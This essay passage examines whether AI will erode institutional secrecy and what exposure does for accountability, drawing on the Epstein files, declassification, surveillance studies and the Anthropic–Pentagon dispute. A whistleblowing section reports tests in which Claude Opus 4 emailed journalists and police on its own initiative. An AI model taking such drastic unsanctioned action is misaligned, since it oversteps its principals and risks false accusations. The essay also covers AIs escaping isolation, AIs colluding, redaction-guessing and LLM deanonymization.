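A lawyer for some of the victims said the release had exposed the names of nearly 100 women. The department put its error rate at 0.1% of pages, which comes to over 3,000 pages. Victims' lawyers had given the department a list of 350 names in December, and said a simple keyword search would have caught many of the mistakes.

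Good search tools made this harm worse because anyone could look up an exposed name in seconds. Copies also made it harder to undo. 404 Media notes that the Reddit user's database is available as a torrent, a file shared among many computers, so nobody can easily delete it. This makes it hard for a government to remove evidence, but it would also make it hard to remove a victim's address.

Courts have had limited success in getting more files released. In June a judge ordered the department to hand over more files or explain why not, and it declined to release more and defended its redactions (ABC News, *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate*, 2026). A year after the first Act, Congress was still disputing what the department had withheld, and it responded with a second bill. The bill would let people sue the attorney general over withheld or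 redacted files, and it passed the House by 419 votes to 4 on 1 December (ABC News, *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill*, 2026). The Senate agreed the next day, and the bill went to the president (Berger, *Second Epstein transparency bill heads to Trump after a unanimous Senate vote*, 2026).

### From hiding facts to steering attention

The release didn't settle what had happened, and it revived conspiracy theories about a "client list", though the FBI had found no evidence that one existed. The department had included everything the public had sent to the FBI, and warned that some of it might be fake. People also circulated AI-generated pictures of politicians with Epstein, and a local branch of Britain's Labour Party shared one showing its opponent Nigel Farage.

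Careful people made mistakes too. Congressman Ro Khanna, who had introduced the Act, read out the names of six men from the uncensored files and called them "likely incriminated". Four of them had no connection to Epstein. The department explained that investigators had put those four in a photo line-up years earlier. Khanna admitted the error but blamed the department for not explaining sooner.

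Confusion like this makes it easier for institutions to steer attention, which the LessWrong essay predicts they will do. The essay compares this to timed chess, where both players can see every piece but neither has time to consider every move. An institution with something embarrassing in a public archive can release it late on a Friday, bury it among duplicates, or publicize something else that is also true.

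Some of this happened with the Epstein files, whether or not anyone intended it. The Act required a list of the officials and other prominent people named in the files. In February, Bondi sent Congress about 340 names without distinguishing Epstein's associates from people mentioned once in passing. The list included the singer Janis Joplin, who died when Epstein was 17. Khanna accused Bondi of "purposefully muddying the waters". Such a list can mislead even if every name on it is accurate. Politicians also used the files selectively. According to the Associated Press, candidates ran more than 350 different advertisements mentioning Epstein in the last two months before the midterm elections.

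AI could help by sorting the 340 names according to how each person appears in the documents. But hardly anyone will read three million pages, so most people will rely on a summary. Whoever builds the summarising tool can influence what they see. A biased summary may contain no false statements, which makes it much harder to expose than the fake letter. If a few companies run the assistants that most people use, those companies could become more powerful as secrecy declines.

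### Secrets that governments release too early

The Epstein reviewers had to work fast and mostly protect names. Intelligence agencies have more time, but also larger archives and more dangerous secrets. Adam Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, examines how AI affects these agencies. He used to chair the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and he thinks the government keeps too many secrets.

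American rules call for a review of classified documents after 25 years, but agencies often don't have enough reviewers. Email is about to make this shortage much worse. Barack Obama's presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, more than sixty times as much as Bill Clinton's. AI can help by marking passages that might still be sensitive and recognising material the government has already released elsewhere. The State Department trained models on its human reviewers' past decisions and had used them on more than 450,000 diplomatic cables by 2024.

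A model trained this way learns the reviewers' habits as well as their expertise. If the reviewers kept too much secret, the model probably will too, and it will do so faster. Whoever runs the model also decides how cautious to make it.

Klein's main worry is that foreign spies also have language models. These models learn by predicting missing text, so they are well suited to guessing the words under a redaction. They can use the surrounding sentences and the size of the blacked-out area, which shows roughly how many letters are hidden. A foreign agency could train a model on stolen documents, such as the 1.5 million that the contractor Edward Snowden reportedly took from the National Security Agency. The most useful training data would be censored and uncensored versions of the same document, because comparing them shows exactly what American officials tend to hide.

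Many of the guesses would be wrong, but analysts could follow up the promising ones and try again later with better models. An agency can't take back a page it has released, so it has to judge whether the page is safe against models that don't exist yet.

Guesses like these are much more useful to a spy than to the public, because a spy can act on a hint, while a newspaper that printed a model's guess at a censored name might ruin an innocent person. The *New York Times* team found AI especially unreliable with redactions. AI could therefore help foreign governments uncover secrets without doing much to inform voters.

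Agencies could respond by testing each document against a language model before releasing it. Two Canadian oversight bodies replace sensitive passages with a short description in square brackets, which hides the length of the original. Agencies could also publish summaries instead of documents, or release less. Klein thinks a drastic cut in openness would be "deeply misguided", because intelligence agencies depend on public trust. He also expects that officials who released only what they judged politically significant would be tempted to label awkward cases as technical detail.

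So AI could lead governments to publish more pages with less information in them. Klein did not claim to know which effect is larger, and the answer depends on how much agencies come to fear the models. Models have improved enormously since then, which makes both the help and the danger greater.

### Fewer people to leak

The most serious objection to the end-of-secrecy argument is that institutions could become better at keeping secrets if AI replaces human insiders. Many famous secrets came out because an insider talked, and Dennett and Roy use Snowden to show that a single person can disrupt a huge organisation.

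Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 5,000 people know, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If 50 know, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. In Brenner's terms, the first secret has a half-life of about seven weeks and the second about fourteen years.

The 0.1% leak rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.001%, even 5,000 people would keep the secret for a year about 95% of the time. Insiders' choices also aren't fully independent, since they may all stay quiet if they all fear prison or believe in the project. But for any given leak rate, a secret is safer when fewer people know it.

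A secret project could shrink as soon as AI does most of its coding, analysis and paperwork, even if robots are decades away from replacing its electricians. Its leaders could also keep the 50 people they trust most, so the leak rate per person would probably fall along with the number of people.

AI could also make secrets harder to keep. An insider with a good AI system can search all of a company's files and find what matters, whereas an ordinary employee used to see only a small part of them. If each of the 50 became ten times as likely to expose something, the secret would have only about a 61% chance of lasting the year. Outsiders can also break in, and AI is getting very good at finding software flaws.

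AI workers also leave traces. A company can log every instruction it gives them and everything they write, far more than it could record of conversations in a corridor. A court could order the company to produce those logs, if it knew to ask and the company had kept them. But the logs are all in one place, controlled by the people with the secret. Replacing 4,950 employees with AI would therefore remove thousands of partly independent chances of exposure and leave a single archive in their place.

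This makes the insider calculation a stronger argument than the trace calculation for the secrets that matter most here. Unlike a hidden factory, a plan to make an AI system favour its owner needs no suppliers or lorries, and fifty people might be enough to carry it out.

### Could AI systems report wrongdoing?

If AI replaces the people who might have leaked an institution's secrets, perhaps it could leak them itself. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that in tests the model sometimes took drastic action, such as emailing journalists and the police, if it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to the necessary tools and an instruction to show initiative.

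An AI system has some advantages as a whistleblower. It may see much more of an organisation's work than any employee does. Marwala points out that an algorithm has no career or reputation to lose and can't be imprisoned. He means this as a warning about responsibility, but it also means that an AI isn't subject to the threats that keep human witnesses quiet.

However, the company has much more control over an AI system than over an employee. It can train the model to keep quiet, cut its access to email, or switch to an open-weight model and remove any tendency to report. Even without such precautions, 5,000 copies of one model share the same training and would mostly react to the same evidence in the same way, so the company faces something closer to one chance of exposure than to the 5,000 it would face with human employees. It could also test the model on invented crimes to find out in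 advance what it would do.

False reports are another problem. A model often can't distinguish fraud from a training exercise, or from a strange payment that the legal department has already approved. If it handled a billion tasks a month and wrongly reported one in a million, it would make a thousand false accusations a month. A model also can't be held to account in court for a false accusation, as a human whistleblower sometimes can.

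A narrower law could work better. It could require AI systems in certain jobs, such as preparing company accounts, to send specific kinds of evidence to an independent inspector, who would investigate before anyone made an accusation. The inspector would need to verify that the company was running the approved model and had not blocked its reports. Like the Epstein release, this system would depend on a law strong enough to force whoever has the evidence to hand it over.

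## Does AI show institutions more about people than it shows people about institutions?

Software that can find a banker's name in the Epstein files can also find a protester's name in millions of text messages. Institutions have an advantage because they already hold ordinary people's tax returns, phone records and camera footage, while ordinary people have very little information about institutions. The physicist and novelist David Brin thinks the remedy is reciprocal transparency, in which people can also watch the institutions that watch them, but the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks this would make the imbalance worse.

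### Brin's case for looking back

Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that surveillance technology is most dangerous when too few people have it. He expected cameras and databases to keep spreading, and powerful people to use them regardless of the law. He therefore concluded that citizens would do better to insist on watching the people who watch them than to try to stop the surveillance.

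In an essay for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling adapts a grid from the book to set out the alternatives. If only the government has surveillance tools, the result is oppression. If nobody has them, everyone has perfect privacy, but Brin thinks this is impossible because enforcing a ban would itself take surveillance. If only citizens have them, the government is weak, which Brin considers dangerous because a frightened public may hand a strongman new powers in an emergency. Brin's examples include Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933. Brin prefers the remaining option, in which both sides have the tools and the government is strong but accountable.

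Brin gives the example of a restaurant, where diners could eavesdrop on the next table but rarely do because other people would notice them leaning over. Paper screens between the tables would seem more private but would give eavesdroppers cover. The risk of being noticed works well as a deterrent for neighbours but much less well for institutions. When an agency looks someone up in a database, the person usually never finds out. To make these searches visible, a law would have to require the agency to log them and show the logs to an outsider.

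Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, a reply to Schneier, also credits open mutual criticism with ending "4,000 years of feudalism". Markets, science and democracy all depend on people being able to see and correct one another's mistakes, and he thinks they fail when secrecy prevents this. His account leaves out much of the history, including how kings with their own armies and courts broke the power of many feudal lords. Some of those kings tolerated no criticism. Openness better explains how citizens later limited the power of kings.

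Brin concedes in his book that under some conditions transparency fails to produce accountability, and that secrecy may then be the "little guy's" only hope.

### Power as an exponent

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) objected that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. Suppose a police officer stops you and asks for identification. The officer can use your name to search police databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You could ask for the officer's name in return, but you couldn't do much with it.

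Schneier suggested thinking of existing power as an exponent on the value of information. As a formula,

value = (information)^(power)

Give an institution a power of 2 and a citizen a power of 1, and let each start with 10 units of information about the other. The institution's information is worth 10² = 100 and the citizen's is worth 10. The numbers are only illustrative, but they allow a comparison of what happens when either side, or both, gets twice as much information:

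| Who gets twice as much information | Value to institution | Value to citizen | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 to 1 |
| Both | 400 | 20 | 380 | 20 to 1 |
| Only the citizen | 100 | 20 | 80 | 5 to 1 |
| Only the institution | 400 | 10 | 390 | 40 to 1 |

When citizens and institutions are open to each other, the citizen is better off in absolute terms, but the gap between them widens from 90 to 380. If only institutions are open, it narrows slightly, to 80. Schneier therefore wanted cameras on police and on offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and opposed programmes that watch everybody without a warrant.

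However, the table also supports Brin. If institutions will double their information whatever anyone does, the first and third rows are ruled out. Citizens should then look back, because doing so makes the ratio 20 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. So Brin could accept Schneier's exponent entirely. Their disagreement is about whether law can stop institutions from looking.

The formula also assumes that information only adds to its holder's power, when it can also reduce someone else's. In one of Schneier's own examples, New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in 2005. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury. Such a small piece of information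 had a large effect because a court was willing to listen to it.

### Can citizens raise their exponent?

Brin replied that free societies have spent two centuries working on this problem. Citizens can pool their influence in campaign groups, which raises what he calls their "Schneier exponent". An organisation with lawyers can do far more with a police officer's name than the person the officer stopped can.

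Pooling helps, but mutual openness keeps widening the gap until the group's exponent matches the institution's. Doubling everyone's information multiplies the ratio between the two sides by 2 raised to the difference in their exponents. With exponents of 2 and 1, the ratio doubles. If a campaign group has an exponent of 1.5, the ratio still grows by about 41%. AI probably helps small groups, since a few volunteers can now search an archive that used to need a newsroom. It also helps the institution, which can usually buy more compute.

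In another reply, Brin proposes dividing the powerful and setting them against one another: regulators against tycoons, unions against managers, lawyers against large companies. This is his best point, because a citizen doesn't need to match the Justice Department's power if Congress can force it to open its files. But the approach works only while the rivals keep opposing one another, and companies that compete for customers may still agree on how much the public should know.

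Brin's last reply is that nobody can enforce transparency that applies only to the powerful, because someone has to decide who counts as powerful enough to be watched, and the powerful will influence that decision and exploit the exceptions. He asks whether elites have ever given up their own ability to watch others.

The secret ballot is a counterexample to Brin's claim that one-way privacy never works. It stopped employers and landlords from seeing how people voted, and it has lasted for over a century. It works because a voting booth is simple and anyone can check that the curtain is closed. Limits on searching data are much harder to check. An agency can copy a database without anyone noticing, and the National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records for years. Brin is therefore right to distrust one-way privacy where outsiders can't inspect what the watchers are doing.

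### Rival AIs as watchdogs

Brin extends the argument to AI in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He writes that people usually imagine AI in one of three forms: systems run by a few giant organisations, software that copies itself everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He expects humans will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, so he proposes getting AIs to catch one another, as opposing lawyers do in court.

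This requires each AI to be a distinct individual that others can identify and punish. Brin proposes that every advanced AI keep a "soul kernel" in a specific piece of computer memory. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rival AIs could contact the kernel to confirm whom they were dealing with. They could refuse to do business with any AI that had no kernel. An AI that exposed another's misconduct would earn a reward, such as more memory or processing power.

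Brin (2026) develops the idea in *AIlien Minds*, a book he published in March and has been updating online. In one update, he argues that isolating AI systems on sealed machines gives them an incentive to escape, and that offering them positive incentives to become separate individuals would be safer.

Concentrated ownership is a serious problem for this plan. The soul kernel sits on somebody's computer, and Brin says an AI could lose it if the computer's owner disowned it. An AI that reported its own host could therefore lose its identity. The proposed rewards are also made of compute, which a few companies own, so those companies would be well placed to decide which informers prospered. Brin (2026) partly sees this in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, where he admits that a diverse population of AIs is an inconvenience to "one of the monoliths", and that every competitive system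 needs somebody to make and enforce its rules.

AI systems could also cooperate instead of reporting one another, especially if they came from the same developer and had the same training. A modest version of the proposal might still be useful. A regulator could use one company's model to audit another's, which wouldn't require either model to have a soul.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

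The best evidence on what AI surveillance does for a government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examined whether facial recognition helps an autocratic government and whether selling to the government helps the companies that make it. The paper compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

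Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition systems and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. The timing suggests they bought them for political control as well as ordinary policing.

It was harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest also bought more cameras. The economists got around this by using weather, such as rain, which affects whether people protest but has nothing to do with politics. Good protest weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The effect remained after the economists allowed for differences such as local wealth.

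The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before, including some products for commercial customers. Surveillance contracts strengthen both sides, because the company gets money and may get government data to train on, while the government gets better tools.

The weather comparison is clever but indirect. It can't fully separate the effect of the cameras from that of other measures the same local governments may have taken, such as hiring more police or censoring the news reports from which the database counts unrest. It also can't show whether people were less angry or only more afraid. Still, this is much better evidence than most of the debate relies on, and it concerns technology far weaker than today's. Cameras that recognise faces can find a person in a crowd, but language models can also read what that person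 has written.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, counts 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. That fits the pattern inside China, but a foreign government may buy a camera system for ordinary reasons, so an order does not prove repression.

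There is no comparable evidence of citizens using AI to restrain an autocracy. Chinese citizens also have phones and language models, but they have no independent court where they could take a recording like Crespo's. In Schneier's terms, the government has the higher exponent and is also gaining information faster.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people write under a false name to protect themselves. This used to work reasonably well even when their posts contained clues, because an investigator needed hours to piece together mentions of a dog, a former employer and a home town. Language model agents can now do that work cheaply.

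Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They chose accounts on the technology forum Hacker News whose owners' identities they could confirm, removed the obvious identifying details, and gave the rest to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified about two-thirds of the owners, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

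The researchers also tried matching accounts between large collections without having an agent browse the web. A language model extracted clues from each account's posts, and the system searched for accounts with similar clues. A model then compared the most promising candidates and rejected weak matches. At best, this method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

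These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. The researchers could check the agent's answers only for users who had linked their accounts to their real names somewhere, and such users may leave more clues than someone who is hiding. But a smaller experiment had a similar result with people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing identifying details. In January 2026, the computer scientist Tianshi Li found that ordinary AI tools with web search could link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific papers, in some cases identifying the scientist interviewed.

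These methods help institutions more than ordinary people, although anyone can use them, including a journalist who wants to unmask an official's anonymous account. Officials' names are mostly public, and the conduct they hide is recorded in files that no outside model can read. Ordinary people often post their opinions in public and hide only their names. Re-identification reveals names, so it exposes ordinary people much more than officials.

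AI also makes it riskier to help the public see into institutions. An employee who anonymously describes misconduct on a forum leaves a sample of writing, which the employer could use AI to compare with thousands of that person's emails. If employees know this, some will keep quiet. AI could therefore reduce what the public learns about institutions even if the institutions hide no documents.

### A supplier's terms as a check on the state

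Governments often buy AI from private companies, so a company could try to stop surveillance by refusing to supply the AI. Anthropic tried this in 2026, and two sets of court proceedings have put many of the details on record.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, raised no security objection at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

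That autumn the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Department that AI had changed what surveillance could do in ways "that existing law was not written to address". The dispute centers on this gap in the law. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. This data used to be of limited value because nobody could read it all. An AI system might assemble it into a profile of almost anyone, and each step could be legal.

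The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The Department objected to a company deciding the matter. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, puts this argument well. He says a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep a "private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president.

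On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labeled a supply chain risk. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. His threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it. Amodei refused publicly two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

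Even while the terms were in force, they were a weak check. The Californian court found it undisputed that they were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, directly observe how it used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an analyst had used Claude to profile Americans, the company would probably not have known. The same facts helped Anthropic in court because they undermined the government's claim that the company might sabotage Claude during a military operation, which would have been much more plausible if Anthropic could have enforced its terms.

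The Department also had another supplier available, and by 28 February it had an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes terms that allow "all lawful purposes" and, consistent with existing legal authorities, forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics quickly found gaps in these terms. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

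In some ways OpenAI's arrangement is a stronger check than Anthropic's was. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, controls its safety software and has staff with security clearances involved, so it may be able to notice a violation. But the added clause covers only "intentionally" conducted or "deliberate" surveillance, and an agency could argue that it collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners. OpenAI says the contract keeps today's legal standards in force even if the law changes, but a critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) found nothing in the published text to stop the Department from changing its policies. If the Department breaks the terms, OpenAI says it could end the contract, though Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so could harm the company.

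The courts have split over whether the government could punish Anthropic as it did. On 27 August the Californian court ruled that the President's and Hegseth's actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute Hegseth had cited. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk even with good motives, because it shapes each new version of the model through training. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

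Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

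Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not limit surveillance, because a supplier's refusal restrains a government only if every adequate supplier refuses. The Californian judge, Rita Lin, stressed that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes. It can therefore go to one with looser terms, or run an open-weight model with no enforceable terms.

Littlejohn treats this dispute as a sign of feudal power passing to companies. The outcome so far suggests the opposite, since the government dropped Anthropic, a leading developer, and replaced it within days. But the government remained partly dependent on the company. It gave itself six months to remove Claude, and by April, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

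One clear benefit of Anthropic's refusal was that it made a private negotiation public. OpenAI's clause on purchased data came within days of the public argument. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered". He added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies.

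The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court but draws a similar lesson. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that people's exposure to surveillance shouldn't depend on closed negotiations between the military and a company, and that Congress should write the limits into law. Such a law would also answer Thayer's objection, because it would not be a private veto. It would apply to every supplier, though somebody would still have to check that the agencies obeyed it.

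### Identifying masked officers

Citizens have also tried to use AI to identify officials. During the American immigration raids of 2025, many officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wore masks and showed no names. In August, Politico reported that Dominick Skinner, an activist living in the Netherlands, was working with volunteers to identify them. An AI tool generated the missing part of a partly covered face. The volunteers ran the result through PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, and checked possible matches against social media. By then they had publicly named at least 20 officials.

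This is close to what Brin had in mind, but the method is unreliable. The AI invents the hidden half of the face, so the search engine may return a stranger who resembles the resulting image. Volunteers can filter out many errors by hand, but they have no personnel records to check against.

Officials responded by trying to protect the officers' anonymity. The Department of Homeland Security said officers wore masks because publishing their identities exposed them and their families to attack. Senator Marsha Blackburn had already proposed up to five years in prison for anyone who published a federal officer's name to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. California, however, banned the masks in September 2025, but a federal judge blocked the ban for federal agents the following February because the state had exempted some of its own police.

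The activists also depended on companies. In January 2026 WIRED reported that Meta was blocking links to Skinner's website, ICE List, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The site stayed online, but far fewer people were likely to come across it. Meta has a reasonable interest in stopping people from posting private information, but the case shows how a single owner can limit how citizens use what they find.

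404 Media reported in 2025 that ICE officers could point a phone at someone and search about 200 million images with a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. People could not refuse the scan, and the government could keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

So both sides could put names to faces, as Brin recommends, and what happened next matched Schneier's example of a police stop almost exactly. The officers had official photographs, a legal right to scan people, and the power to detain someone while they checked the result. The volunteers had images of half a face and a commercial search engine. They could publish a correct name and hope that a court, a journalist or an employer would act, but a wrong name could harm a stranger while the officer stayed anonymous.

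## Does exposure restrain powerful people and organisations?

The volunteers who identified masked immigration officers could publish a name, but somebody else had to act on it. Powerful people usually face punishment for misconduct only when information about it comes out, enough people pay attention and agree that it was wrong, and someone with the power to punish them acts.

If each stage has a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of punishment is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If AI made exposure certain, the other three stages would remain, and the chance would rise only to 0.5³, or about 12%. These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to compare other changes:

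| Situation | Exposed | Noticed | Judged wrong | Punished | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Certain exposure | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Certain exposure, with so many scandals that attention halves | 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Certain exposure of someone who is hard to punish | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.25% |
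| Moderate improvement at every stage | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% |

Doubling a small chance of being penalised can still matter. For someone who weighs the gain from cheating against the expected penalty, a 6.25% chance is a deterrent only if the penalty is more than 16 times the gain. At 12.5%, the penalty has to be more than eight times the gain. A fine of ten times the gain would therefore deter them at 12.5% but not at 6.25%.

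The stages also overlap in practice. A prosecutor can act on a file that the public never reads, and public disapproval is itself a punishment for someone who cares about their reputation. But the arithmetic is a reason to look closely at what happens after the facts come out, which economists and political scientists have studied in some unusually good experiments.

### When voters can punish

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government put a summary of their findings online and sent it to the media. The auditors found that one town in Bahia had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The construction firm had given the mayor's family an apartment.

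Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the audit lottery to test whether voters punish corruption. They compared 205 municipalities audited before the October 2004 elections with 168 audited afterwards, where people voted without seeing the audit results. All 373 had first-term mayors who could stand again.

On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The effect depended on how many violations the auditors reported. With two violations, publication cut the chance of re-election by 7 points, or 17%, and with three it cut the chance by almost 14 points. Auditors found corruption in at least 73% of the municipalities, and voters seem to have expected some and punished only the mayors who were more corrupt than they expected.

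The effect was stronger in towns with local radio. In a town with one station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Radio stations weren't assigned by lottery, so other differences between the towns could explain some of this, but Ferraz and Finan got similar results after allowing for education, urbanisation and political competition.

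These audits were hard to dismiss as a smear because they came from an official source that had picked its targets at random. Opposition candidates were also eager to use them. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, the challenger showed the report on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

Information is much less effective without that kind of help. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled the six randomised trials of the Metaketa I project, from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Within two months of an election, the researchers gave individual voters accurate information about their politicians' records by flyer, text message or video. They had committed in advance to a method of analysis and to publishing the results whatever they showed.

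Across 24,007 observations, the estimated effect of bad news about a politician was a 0.4-point increase in support for that politician, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5. The trials would probably have detected a change of mind by five voters in a hundred, but they can't rule out a smaller effect that might decide a close race. Dunning and colleagues also ran 18,886 variations of the analysis and found a significant effect of bad news on vote choice in only 0.6% of them.

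The voters didn't already know all this, since their prior beliefs about their politicians had almost no correlation with the politicians' actual records. In some of the countries, many people had trouble understanding the material, and on average it did not change opinions of a politician's honesty or effort. In terms of the four stages, the information came out but did not hold people's attention or change their judgements.

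The Brazilian trial in this group also told voters about irregularities in municipal accounts, and it found no clear effect either. The 2004 result may differ because a flyer influences voters much less than a month of radio talk and campaign speeches. It may also be partly luck, since it depends on splitting 373 towns by how many violations the auditors reported. The later evidence on corruption in the same towns makes luck less likely to be the full explanation.

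### When auditors and prosecutors can punish

By February 2015, Brazil's audit lottery had picked 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could therefore compare places facing their first audit with places already audited. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%.

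Avis and colleagues then fitted a model of how mayors decide whether to steal. They attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences, and find less support for the idea that elections removed corrupt mayors or deterred others from stealing. The 72% figure depends on the model's assumptions, while the 8% figure comes fairly directly from the lottery.

In one of their simulations, letting every municipality learn about audits in neighbouring ones hardly changes corruption, because some mayors discover that audits are rarer than they had feared. By contrast, raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% reduces it by almost 10%.

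Even with courts involved, the improvement was modest. Auditors found that about 30% of the money they examined had not gone where it was meant to, and an 8% reduction would still leave that share at nearly 28%.

Telling officials in advance that they would definitely be audited had a larger effect. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken told a random selection of them that an audit was certain. When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate their actual cost and compared this with what the villages said they had spent.

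On average, about 24% of the project money was missing. Making an audit certain cut the missing share by 8 percentage points. It also led project officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives, so they may have replaced some of the theft with favouritism.

Olken also tried involving ordinary villagers more in the checking. Sending hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials had to explain their spending. Some villages also got anonymous comment forms. Neither measure had a detectable effect on the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not from materials, which made up three-quarters of the cost. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because elsewhere village leaders could steer them to their own supporters.

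Many development specialists concluded that audits from above work and public scrutiny doesn't. The political scientist Jonathan Fox disagrees in *Social Accountability* (2015). He points out that the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and that officials who had stolen money rarely faced prosecution but more often had to give it back in front of their neighbours. On this reading, the audits worked mainly because the village would hear the results.

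This is a fair correction, but the experiment can't confirm it because Olken didn't test audits whose findings were kept secret. The Indonesian government later audited more than 80% of local projects in 70,000 villages, but its monitoring data can't settle the question either, because they don't show whether anyone still read the results aloud.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same experiment in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption* and found stronger evidence for public scrutiny. They separated the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. Involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was expected, but had no effect where one was. They argue that people stop checking when a credible auditor will do it for them. That would make citizens most useful where official oversight is absent, at least when officials have to keep living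 among the people who monitor them.

### Cameras and leaks

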